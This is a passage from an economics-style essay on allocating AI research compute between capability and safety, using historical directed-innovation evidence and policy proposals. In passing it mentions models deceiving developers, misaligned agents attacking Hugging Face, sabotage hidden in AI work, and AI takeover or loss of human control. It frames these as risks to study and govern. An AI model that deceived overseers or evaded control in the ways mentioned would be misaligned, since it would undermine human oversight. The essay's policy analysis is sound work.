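| 2 | 0.5 | 9.2% | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.9% | 0.63 |

### Why the share and the progress can move apart

The table has two cases with a safety share of 9.2%, and safety falls behind in one but catches up in the other. When a is 2 and ε is 0.5, safety research gets more chips because it has fallen behind, but too few to close the gap.

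The reverse happens when a and ε are both 0.5. Safety research becomes so productive that funders shift toward capability, and safety loses about a third of its share. Safety still progresses faster relative to capability than it did before.

Relative progress matters more for risk. In Gan's model, danger builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability and with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both, so the risk depends on how much safety knowledge exists when each new capability arrives. By the time a given capability arrives, safety researchers will have made 63% as much progress as they would have at the old balance if relative progress rises to 1.59, and 40% as much if it rises to 2.52.

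Even if the balance between the two directions stays the same, doubling the speed of both would halve the time governments have to respond to each new capability. Chan and colleagues point out that understanding and responding to a new technology already takes years.

### The forecast and what it depends on

The evidence doesn't support values of a as high as 2 or as low as 0.5. At the central estimate of a = 1, safety's share stays at 6% whatever ε is, and automation leaves relative progress unchanged. The next table sets a to each end of its plausible range, then keeps a at 1 and changes κ by a factor of two.

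| Change | Share, ε = 2 | Relative progress, ε = 2 | Share, ε = 0.5 | Relative progress, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.6 | 4.5% | 1.87 | 8.0% | 1.37 |
| a = 0.7 | 7.5% | 0.62 | 4.8% | 0.79 |
| κ doubles | 2.5% | 1.59 | 3.9% | 1.26 |
| κ halves | 13.9% | 0.63 | 9.2% | 0.79 |

Without new policy, safety would get between about 4.5% and 8% of research compute. On the original question, the split is much closer to twenty to one than to two to one. The range widens over time if each direction builds only on its own results. In the earlier three-period example, path dependence alone took safety's share to 3.2% or 10.1%.

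The share is more sensitive to κ than to a, but a given percentage change in a affects relative progress twice as much as the same change in κ. A forecast of risk therefore depends most on a. The least known parameter is ε, which nobody has measured for capability and safety. Even a large error in ε hardly changes the result as long as a is close to 1, but if a turns out to be far from 1, ε determines whether the share goes up or down.

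A large rise in demand for safety could offset an unfavorable a. If a is 2 and λ is 0.5, safety needs four times as much compute relative to capability to restore the old balance of progress, which gives it a share of about 20%. A company divides its compute in proportion to what payers spend on each direction. At the old balance of progress, payers will spend four times as much on safety relative to capability only if they value each unit of safety progress four times as much. This holds for any ε. If a is 1.6, the top of the plausible range, demand for safety would have to rise about 2.6-fold.

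In the earlier race example, competition between companies doubled κ, and the harm they ignored tripled it. A fourfold change would require removing both causes.

Keeping the share at 6% is much easier. If a is 2 and ε is 2, relative demand for safety has to rise by only 41%. If a is 2 and ε is 0.5, relative demand could fall by half and the share would still be 6%. In both cases, capability progress would double relative to safety progress, while the company could truthfully report that its safety share had not changed.

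The fourfold figure depends heavily on λ. Demand for safety has to rise only 2.4-fold if λ is 0.8, because extra compute then adds nearly proportional progress, but 32-fold if λ is 0.2, because most of the extra compute then goes into duplicated work.

### The same calculation by task

Using a single value of *a* for all safety research hides a large difference between tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capability research because researchers can't directly observe whether a deployed model will act against its developers' aims. They have to infer this from evidence such as behavioral tests or experiments on weaker models, and deciding what that evidence implies is a fuzzy task.

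*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives examples of tasks that are hard to supervise, including getting a model to reveal what it knows and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge.

Suppose a company divides the 6% it spends on safety equally between well-measured and conceptual work. Suppose also that automation doubles the output of capability research, quadruples the output of well-measured safety work and leaves the output of conceptual work unchanged. If funders can substitute equally easily between any two of these three kinds of research, the model gives the following results.

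| Research | Share, ε = 2 | Progress relative to capability, ε = 2 | Share, ε = 0.5 | Progress relative to capability, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-measured safety work | 4.7% | 2.52 | 1.9% | 1.59 |
| Conceptual safety work | 1.9% | 0.40 | 4.7% | 0.63 |

Safety's total share is 6.6% in both cases, but the money goes to opposite kinds of work, so a company that published only the total would hide the difference. Conceptual work falls behind capability in both cases, but much further when payers treat the kinds of safety as substitutes, as customers who see only benchmark scores probably do.

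People who direct safety research may disagree with customers about what to fund. Africa argues that as running experiments gets cheaper, senior researchers with good judgment become much more valuable, which is what an ε below 1 implies. A philanthropist who agreed would fund conceptual work just as customers were moving their money out of it.

The assumption that AI does not help conceptual work may also be too pessimistic. If all conceptual work gained the factor of two that Africa expected for formalization, it would keep pace with capability research in this example. The forecast for conceptual safety is therefore less certain than the forecast for jailbreaks or deception, where agents have already produced good methods.

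### Errors that change the result

**Reading a share as progress.** Treating safety research's share of compute as a measure of its progress ignores both productivity and growth in total compute. If total compute grows fast enough, safety research can get more chips even while its share falls. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the work scales. In Gan's model, safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. That would be realistic if larger models took proportionally more compute to study, but too pessimistic if researchers could learn most of what they need from small ones.

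**Using today's task mix.** AI changes the mix by shortening some tasks more than others. In the earlier illustration, expert judgment took 50 of 100 days of safety research before AI and 50 of 70 days with it. If AI then doubled the speed of all the other tasks, safety research would take 14% less time and capability research 23% less, raising a from about 1.3 to 1.4 before accounting for compute. Such gains could come soon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at some easily checked programming tasks that would take a person years. But if models also get better at judgment, a could fall.

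A forecast can mistakenly count verifiability twice. A trial that measures the time to finish and review work already includes both effects of verifiability, on what AI can do and on how long people take to check it. Suppose such a trial gives an a of 1.3, and a forecaster multiplies it by another 1.3 because safety is hard to verify. With an ε of 2, this lowers the forecast share from 5.1% to 4.3% without any new evidence. Verifiability belongs in κ only to the extent that buyers pay less for safety they can't confirm.

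Comparing labor speedups while ignoring chips can give the wrong direction for the forecast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of capability progress takes roughly a tenfold speedup of researchers' labor, because researchers also need compute to test ideas and because easy improvements run out. Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about 12. If safety researchers reported only 6, dividing the two would give an *a* of 2, which would mean that automation favors capability. But if labor is 30% of the cost of capability research and 60% of the cost of safety research, as in the earlier example, the amount of research rises 2.1-fold for capability and 2.9-fold for safety when σ is 1. With λ at 0.5, *a* is then about 0.85, so automation favors safety.

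### Published figures to watch

Anthropic's safety share is the most direct test of the forecast. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such figures. The forecast is wrong if the share for mid-2027, measured with the same definitions and averaged over several weeks, is below 4.5% or above 8%, unless a new law or a coordinated slowdown has intervened. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing compute figures every two weeks, which would make the comparison less likely to be distorted by a single training run.

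The definition of safety research also needs checking. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. If a company with a 6% safety share added that much to its research compute and counted it as safety research, its share would rise to 22% without any new research. Counting published papers avoids this problem but has a worse one. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* notes that the companies publish little of their work on the capabilities of language models.

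A share within the forecast range could still result from two errors that cancel out, so the value of a needs its own test. For capability research, METR has estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. According to Lorica, the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Suppose a later assessment finds that AI has made capability research four times as fast. The forecast that a is no higher than 1.6 would then be wrong unless AI had also made safety research at least 2.5 times as fast. Surveys that compare safety teams with other teams, which Chan and colleagues recommend, would help show whether it had, provided they ask about results and not just time saved.

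Anthropic and OpenAI have also published the pretraining loss of their successive models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. It provides a second way to track how fast capabilities improve, but it would not show a speedup that came entirely from reinforcement learning.

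The main test of the forecast that conceptual safety work gains little from automation is how many useful evaluations AI systems design. In METR's November tests, staff found none of the models' evaluations useful. If a repeat within a year finds that half are useful, the forecast is wrong, even if safety's share of compute is still 6%.

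## Learning from past attempts to redirect innovation

If the relative productivity gain, a, were 1.6, demand for safety would have to rise about 2.6-fold (1.6 squared) for safety progress to keep pace with capability progress, because progress in the model grows only with the square root of compute. Governments have some experience of shifting demand from one kind of invention to another, mostly in energy. Economists usually measure the results in patents, because a patent records what an invention does, who made it and when they applied. Most patents have little commercial value, and companies keep some inventions secret, but patents usually separate the two directions more clearly than research budgets do.

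### Energy prices after the oil crises

Oil became much more expensive in the 1970s, which gave inventors much the same incentive as an energy tax, though no government intended it as a research policy. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how invention responded. He counted energy patents as a share of all patent applications, so that a change in patent law would not look like a response to prices.

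*Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) reports a fast first response, with solar patents rising from 10 in 1972 to 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Across 11 energy technologies, a 10% rise in energy prices led to about 3.5% more patenting in the long run. This increase built up gradually because inventors judge future prices partly by past ones. Popp's estimates imply that 17% of the effect came in the first year and 61% within five years.

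Some of the early patents probably did not cover new ideas. In an earlier draft, Popp (1999) suggests that inventors took some existing ideas "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. Similarly, the vaccine studies found more trials of existing technology but no sign of more early research.

Energy prices kept rising until 1981, but patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Other inventors were less likely to cite the later patents, which suggests that those patents offered less to build on. A lasting rise in demand can therefore produce only a temporary burst of invention. The same could happen in AI safety if new funding goes first to problems with good benchmarks and agents use up the easy improvements within months.

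Public research money seems to have attracted few private inventors. The 1999 draft estimates that the American government had to spend over $100 million more on energy research to induce one additional private patent, while the average patent took about $1 million of research. This comparison doesn't measure everything public research achieves, because it leaves out the government's own patents. The government also shifted its aims in 1981 from developing marketable technology to long-term, risky projects.

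Ley, Stucki and Woerter later studied industries in a larger group of 18 rich countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, industries produced 3.4% more green innovations, and the ratio of green to other innovations rose by 4.8%. These figures imply that other innovation fell by a little over 1%, so most of the rise in the ratio came from growth in green innovation.

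### Fuel prices and car patents

Cars provide better evidence on whether the harmful direction shrinks. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied the patents of 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. They classified patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on combustion engines as dirty. They counted only inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, which leaves out most minor ones.

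Fuel taxes differ between countries, and car makers sell in different places, so an increase in German fuel tax matters more to some companies than to others. Aghion and colleagues calculated a fuel price for each company, based on where it had taken out patents before the study period. They then compared companies whose prices had changed by different amounts. A worldwide trend, such as growing concern about the climate, affects all companies, so it can't explain the differences between them.

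A 10% higher fuel price led to about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Higher electricity prices appeared to have the opposite effect, as we would expect if companies were responding to the cost of running each kind of car. But these estimates are uncertain. The effects were less than half as large when estimated from fuel taxes alone instead of full prices, and there was no clear effect on clean patents under one alternative statistical method.

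Fuel prices had a small effect, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on "grey" patents, which cover ways to make combustion engines use less fuel. Government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents but slightly increased grey ones, probably because most of the money was for energy efficiency. Similarly, if most of a government's "AI safety" subsidies go to making chatbots more reliable, it should expect more reliable chatbots but not necessarily better ways to detect deception.

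Aghion and colleagues also tested for path dependence by checking whether a company's past patents predicted its next ones. A company with 10% more past dirty patents filed about 5.5% more new dirty patents but only 1.3% more clean ones. A company with 10% more past clean patents filed 3% more new clean patents and no more dirty ones. A company also filed 2.7% more clean patents if other companies with inventors in the same countries had 10% more clean patents.

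Together, these effects eventually shrink dirty technology's lead, but very slowly. If its lead in accumulated patents is 10% larger at every company, its lead in new patents is only about 7% larger, so new research is slightly less one-sided than old research. In the researchers' simulation, clean knowledge overtakes dirty knowledge only well after 2030 if fuel prices stay at their 2005 level. A permanent 40% increase in fuel prices brings the date forward to 2020, which is still 15 years after the increase.

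Path dependence also makes a policy more effective once it starts to work, because each new clean patent makes further ones more likely. When Aghion and colleagues removed this feedback from the simulation, the same 40% increase had a much smaller effect.

### A carbon market and a sulfur rule

In 2005 the European Union launched a carbon market, which makes power stations and large factories hand in a tradable permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The market covered more than 12,000 sites and about 40% of the Union's greenhouse gas emissions.

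Only sites above a certain size have to take part in the EU carbon market, so two similar companies can face different rules because one has a slightly larger furnace. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this to measure the market's effect. They matched 3,428 regulated companies with unregulated ones in the same country and industry that had similar sales, ages and patent records, then compared how each group's patenting changed between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009.

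The market increased low-carbon patents at the matched companies by about 36%, with a plausible range of 20% to 69%, but that was only 84 extra patents. If the effect per company was the same at all 5,568 regulated companies in the data, the increase was 183 patents, or 9%. The percentage is lower because the companies without a match already filed far more patents. Either way, the market raised the European total of low-carbon patents by less than 1%.

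Low-carbon technology's share of European patents doubled within a few years of 2005, but the carbon market explains only about 2% of the rise in low-carbon patenting. Judging the policy by the trend alone would have greatly overstated its effect. If safety's share of AI compute rose after a new law, it would be easy to make the same mistake.

The gap between regulated and unregulated companies appeared only around 2008, when emissions limits tightened. Permits had cost about €10 per tonne on average and at times almost nothing. Companies could also reduce emissions without inventing anything, by running gas plants more and coal plants less.

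Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no sign that low-carbon research displaced other research. The regulated companies' other patents rose by about 2%. They did not count patents for dirty technologies separately, so their study can't show whether research on burning coal declined.

The market's overall effect was small partly because the companies it regulated had filed only about one in twelve low-carbon patents in the five years before it opened. Companies that had previously shared a patent with a regulated company, and might have hoped to sell it new technology, showed no clear response. Coverage should be less of a problem in AI, where a rule for a handful of companies would cover most frontier research.

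The design of a rule also affects what inventors improve. Before 1990, most new American coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulfur dioxide from their smoke. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulfur, since companies gained nothing by exceeding 90%. A 1990 law introduced tradable permits, so every extra ton removed could save money. Companies then filed fewer scrubber patents, but the new inventions removed more sulfur. In 1995 plants installed 11 new scrubbers that removed at least 95%.

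However, Calel and Dechezleprêtre cite research showing that the improvement came mainly in the early years, and many plants met their limits by switching to lower-sulfur coal.

A requirement that AI models resist 90% of jailbreak attempts could have the same result as the old scrubber rule. Companies would look for the cheapest way to reach 90%, and a method that reached 99% would be worth no more to them unless customers or insurers paid for the difference.

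### Solar subsidies and cheap gas

Solar panels cost about $100 per watt of capacity in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30. Governments created much of the demand by paying people to install panels or guaranteeing a high price for the electricity they produced. These subsidies made panels a good investment even for buyers who didn't care about the climate.

Falling costs alone do not prove that subsidies caused innovation, since manufacturers might have found the same improvements anyway. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2023) addresses this with a model of competition among solar manufacturers. Leaving aside any effect on innovation, subsidies increased worldwide panel installations by 49% between 2010 and 2015. Counting the innovation they caused raises the estimate of their benefits to society by at least 22%. Some of these benefits went to countries that hadn't paid for the subsidies,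 because manufacturers sell the same improved panels everywhere. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay, and the same might be true of AI safety research.

Research can also shift away from clean technology. In the late 2000s, new drilling methods let American companies extract large amounts of gas from shale. Gas is expensive to ship overseas, so it became much cheaper in North America than elsewhere. Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous (2023) study the consequences in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*. Gas power emits less carbon than coal power, so emissions fell at first. But cheap gas also competes with wind and solar power, and from about 2010 clean patents fell relative to fossil fuel patents.

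In their model, the gas boom can raise emissions in the long run because research stays focused on fossil fuels. With a carbon tax and larger subsidies for clean research, the same boom could have been good for the climate and the economy. The fall in clean patents probably had other causes besides cheap gas, since several European governments also cut their solar subsidies in those years.

The European Patent Office and the International Energy Agency reported in 2021 that the number of low-carbon energy patents worldwide had started to grow again after 2016, but much more slowly than before it fell.

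Cheap natural gas partly solved the problem of carbon emissions, but it made clean energy less profitable. A cheap filter that blocks most of an AI model's visible misbehavior could have a similar effect. Customers would be safer at first, but they would have less reason to pay for research on why the model misbehaves. In Acemoglu and Rafey's model, geoengineering discourages clean research because companies expect weaker policy, whereas cheap gas reduced demand for that research even without any change in policy.

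### Ozone and radiation scanners

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and they damage the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later revisions required them to stop almost completely by 1996.

The Montreal Protocol seems to have caused much of the research that made it affordable, rather than relying only on substitutes that were already available. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared the number of patents and scientific articles that mentioned CFC substitutes with the number about other chemicals. Work on substitutes increased greatly after the treaty was signed in 1987.

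The demand came from the knowledge that CFCs would soon be unavailable. Expectations had also mattered before the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. Unlike most energy policies, the treaty almost eliminated the harmful product. It created demand for chemicals that spared the ozone layer, and the industry supplied them, but some turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

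Medical scanners are a closer parallel to AI because the safety improvement is part of the product. In October 2009, news media reported that a Los Angeles hospital had given more than 200 patients about eight times the intended dose of radiation during brain scans. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) compares patents and new products for radiation scanners with those for other medical technology before and after the reports. Inventors filed more patents on ways to control or reduce the dose, and manufacturers launched more new products.

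After the news, hospitals and patients knew more about the scanners' danger, though the scanners were no more dangerous than before. Hospitals wanted machines with lower doses and could check the dose before buying. American regulators also started a campaign against unnecessary radiation in 2010, so the news may not have been the only cause. Doctors kept using scanners, and manufacturers kept improving the scanners' images.

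### Is alignment the clean energy of AI?

Some supporters of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, hope it will follow the path of solar power. For decades, people regarded solar power as an expensive luxury, but public support helped make it cheap, and many buyers now choose it for its price. Companies could likewise come to want alignment for commercial reasons, as has already happened with training on human feedback.

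The comparison with clean energy works best for safety that customers notice. It is less convincing for research on keeping very capable models under control, because an individual customer gains little from paying for it. Solar power attracted people who didn't care about the climate because it also supplied their electricity, but research on a danger that only future models will pose may have no such second use.

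The historical cases also differ in whether the harmful direction shrank.

| Case | Source of the demand | When the response appeared | What happened to the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy patents | Higher energy prices | Within a year, then growing for years | Other innovation fell slightly |
| Car patents | Higher fuel prices | The following year | Dirty patents fell |
| European carbon market | Permits for emissions | After about three years | Other patents rose slightly |
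| Shale gas | Cheaper gas | Within a few years | Fossil patents gained on clean ones |
| Ozone | A treaty banning CFCs | Within a few years | CFCs almost disappeared |
| Scanners | News of overdoses | Within a few years | Scanning continued |

The clearest declines were in patents for dirty cars and in CFCs. In both cases, the harmful product itself became more expensive or illegal, and a substitute could do the same job. An electric car can replace a petrol car, and a refrigerator can work without CFCs. A safety method cannot replace a capable model, so an AI company that does more safety research still wants more capability.

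That makes AI safety more like a grey patent or a safer scanner, whose benefits can disappear as people use the product more. If each scan used 30% less radiation but doctors did 50% more scans, patients as a group would receive 5% more radiation. Similarly, the fuel efficiency of American cars rose by only 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while their horsepower rose by 80%, according to figures that Aghion and colleagues cite. Manufacturers used most of the improvement in engines for power. AI companies could do the same by giving a more reliable agent longer tasks and more access to other systems until the total risk is as high as before.

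The risks from AI are also harder to measure than pollution. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so a government can charge every factory the same price per tonne. No comparable unit exists for the chance that a model will deceive its developers. The scrubber and scanner cases show that inventors respond well when buyers or regulators can measure a danger. They provide much less evidence about dangers that nobody can measure yet.

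Compute is AI's closest equivalent to fuel, and a government could meter and tax it. But a fuel tax favors electric cars because they burn no fuel, while a compute tax would also fall on safety research. It would also reward companies for finding algorithms that need less compute, which is capability research. Exempting safety research would help only if the government could tell which projects were safety research.

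A shift of the size needed may be achievable. If a is 1.6 and the elasticity of substitution, ε, is 1, capability progress becomes 1.6 times as fast relative to safety progress. Patents also measure progress rather than the resources behind it, so the car industry allows a rough comparison. Shifting its patents from dirty to clean by the same factor would take a fuel price increase of about 36%. That is similar to the rise in average fuel prices during the 1990s, though car drivers and AI customers are too different for this to be a forecast.

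Time could be a greater obstacle. The energy transition has taken decades, while the length of well-defined tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, if a policy took a year to work, models would by then be able to complete tasks eight times as long.

AI companies can redirect their research faster than car makers can. But part of the delay in energy innovation came from inventors waiting to see whether higher prices would last, and faster research does not remove that uncertainty. If ε is 1, a doubling of demand for safety would eventually raise safety's share of research compute from 6% to about 11%. If AI companies adjusted their expectations as slowly as energy inventors did, the share would be only 6.7% after the first year. A treaty with fixed dates, like the one for CFCs, could shorten the wait if companies believed governments would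 enforce it.

AI companies also have less room to expand safety and capability research at the same time. The companies in the European carbon market increased their low-carbon patents without reducing other research, but an AI company with a fixed number of chips has to take compute for safety research from something else. If it takes that compute from capability research rather than from customers, capability research slows down even without a ban or a tax.

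## Choosing a policy to move automated research toward safety

A government that wants safety to get more than 6% of research compute can change several quantities in the two-direction model. Liability, standards and purchase commitments raise what companies earn from safety, which lowers relative demand for capability, κ. Benchmarks and early access to new models make safety research more productive, which lowers the relative productivity gain, a. Subsidizing chips for safety research makes it cheaper, and a cap on capability research or a minimum share for safety limits the research split, r, directly.

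### Raising demand for safety

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. In an earlier example, companies received only a third of what their safety research was worth to the industry, which tripled κ. If liability corrected this and the elasticity of substitution, ε, were 1, safety's share would rise from 6% to 16%.

Suppose a company can choose between two designs for an agent. The first would earn $10 billion but has a 10% chance of causing $30 billion of damage, while the second would earn $8 billion and is harmless. A company that must pay for all the damage expects to net $7 billion from the first design, so it builds the second. The regulator doesn't need to know the probability of damage in advance. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, it expects to net $9.5 billion from the first design and builds that one.

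*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) models two competing research paths whose harms are uncertain. (Gans is a different economist from Gan, who modeled the allocation of compute.) In many of the cases Gans studies, liability works better than restrictions imposed in advance, but the best policy depends on the size of the potential harm relative to the benefits. Gans also finds that it can make sense to put more research into a harmful technology, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to spread research evenly.

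*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses three problems that liability may not solve for frontier AI: the risk of bankruptcy, the race for market share, and safety research that costs a lot upfront and also benefits rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to keep existing liability law but doesn't think it is enough by itself. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Amodei, agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

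Standards can cover harms that are too large for liability, because a company has to meet them before anything goes wrong. They work when an inspector can measure the danger. But a fixed standard, like the sulfur rule for coal plants, gives nobody a reason to exceed it. The White House accord of September 2026 is a weak version because its commitments are voluntary. Its signatories have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

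A purchase commitment could fund safety methods that no single customer would buy. For example, a government might promise $1 billion for a method that catches 95% of the sabotage that independent testers hide in an AI model's work. If nobody succeeds, the government pays nothing. But officials have to define success before they know what the solution looks like, which is hard for dangers that nobody can measure yet.

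### Making safety research more productive or cheaper

A good benchmark turns a problem that needs expert judgment into one that AI agents can work on by themselves. Suppose new benchmarks double the productivity of safety research, so that a falls from 1 to 0.5. Safety then progresses faster relative to capability at any ε, but its share of compute falls if ε is below 1. A government that judged the benchmarks by compute shares might cancel a program that was working. The main risk is that agents raise the scores while dangers without a benchmark get less attention.

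Early access gives outside researchers more time to study a model before the next one replaces it. If a company releases a model every four months and a study takes three, the results of a study started on release day apply to the newest model for one month. With two months of early access, they apply for three months. Early access is less useful to researchers who can't afford the chips to run the model, and it creates more opportunities for theft.

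Subsidies can supply chips for safety research. Nvidia has promised British safety researchers $250 million in computing over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). That is $50 million a year, enough to keep about 1,900 chips running at $3 per chip-hour. Anthropic spent $50 million on chips and infrastructure every 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The pledge could still help university groups a great deal if their projects need only a few chips.

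Subsidizing AI companies' own safety research is more expensive because the government also pays for work they would have done anyway. Suppose a company has $10 billion of research compute and an ε of 1. If the government pays half the cost of its safety research, safety's share rises from 6% to 11.3%. The government spends about $570 million to get $530 million of extra safety research. The subsidy also gives the company a reason to label other projects as safety research.

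### Who should give up the compute

To give safety research more compute, a company has to take it from serving customers or from capability research. Gan compares these two options in a model of one company, covering the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

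The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. If it hasn't happened yet, its chance per month is

hazard = [h + k · speed] · e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly risk from having models at the current level of capability, k is the risk from each further gain, and speed is how fast capability is rising. S is safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves all later hazard. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

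Gan assumes a 75% probability at full speed, which makes H about 1.39. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and not from data. Gan interprets another judgment in that example to mean that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability to 40%, and derives the productivity of safety research from it. The regulator then looks for the safest division of compute under which customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth, and no capability arrives more than 12 months late.

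Taking compute from customers immediately reduces the services they receive but does not delay better models. Taking it from capability research does delay them, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability but also keeps the world at each level of risk for longer. On balance, a percentage point of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

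Whether that is worth the delay depends on what happens to the capability team's chips at the end of the period, when the company no longer needs them for research. If the chips can serve customers, finishing sooner gives customers much more computing, so delay causes a large loss of services. Otherwise, delay only postpones better models. The table gives the reduction in H for each unit of services lost, when safety already has about 15% of compute.

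| Chips freed at the end | Taking compute from customers | Taking compute from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| All can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The compute should come from customers in the first case and from capability research in the second. The answer changes when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the period ends.

The conclusion also flips if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, because losing one percentage point then slows research less. In Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that the compute should come from its capability research, although not all of the 73% is research. Taking more compute from customers has a similar effect, because each further chip is worth more to them when they have less compute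 left. At some point, slowing research becomes the smaller loss.

### Why safety compute should come early

If customers pay to raise safety's share of compute from 5% to a constant 14.8%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the extra compute at the start lowers it to 51% at the same cost to customers. In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share falls in steps until it returns to 5% halfway through the gain in capability. A simpler schedule, which gives safety 26% for the first 30% of the gain and 5% afterward, lowers the probability to 52%.

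Early safety knowledge is valuable because it reduces almost all the danger still to come. It also requires giving up less, because a given share of compute is fewer chips at the start and customers get less from the weaker models. Waiting makes sense only if safety research becomes much more productive later, which in Gan's model means more than a threefold rise over the period. Automation might raise productivity that much for safety work with good benchmarks but not for conceptual work, which is a reason to fund conceptual work and the design of benchmarks first.

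The fall from 75% to 51% follows from assumed risks and is not a prediction. The policy removes about half of H whether the probability of catastrophe starts at 75% or 25%. The result depends much more on assuming that the danger ends with the period. When Gan lets the danger continue, a fixed division of compute with the same loss to customers leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

### Caps and minimum shares

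Direct limits suit a race between companies because a company that slows down alone loses its lead, but a rule for all of them can leave their order unchanged. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for everything else, including capability research. They also suggest a temporary pause, a limit on each company's total risk, and a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

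Others would tighten the rules as models improve. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes giving safety 25% of compute by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's capability index, where GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and a larger share after that. The 25% is based on ptd's estimate that safety accounts for 20% to 30% or more of nuclear plants' capital costs. ptd admits that 25% isn't enough for AI but thinks companies might accept it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof) favors layered limits on research compute over a pause, so that the extra time comes at the most dangerous levels of capability.

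Dean and Larsen published the most detailed plan for a cap on capability research in November 2026. Once companies publish audited figures on their compute, they would have to keep capability research below a maximum share of it. In the plan's example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. Research that doesn't advance capability rises only from 4% to 11%. About 70% of the freed compute goes to customers, so a cap alone doesn't ensure that safety research gets much more.

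Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to agree on a more durable policy.

Other models suggest a delay of this size is plausible. With Gan's assumptions about compute, cutting capability research from 66% to 15% would lengthen the 18-month period to about 27 months. If total compute didn't grow, the period would take almost 38 months, so growth in compute cancels more than half of the delay. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that cutting research compute tenfold and freezing it would make this period about six times as long, with a range of 3.5 to 8. By the same relationship, a cut from 66% to 15% would make it about three times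 as long, adding about a year if it would otherwise have taken six months.

A rule that only postponed training runs would do less, because companies could keep developing better algorithms and apply them all at once when training resumed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang" and therefore prefers limits on research compute.

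### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei has become the best-known supporter of slowing down among the heads of AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it helps build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents can do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

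Amodei also writes in the essay that he didn't support a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so they could teach researchers little about alignment. Current models do show such behavior, and he believes that studying it for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then with other governments.

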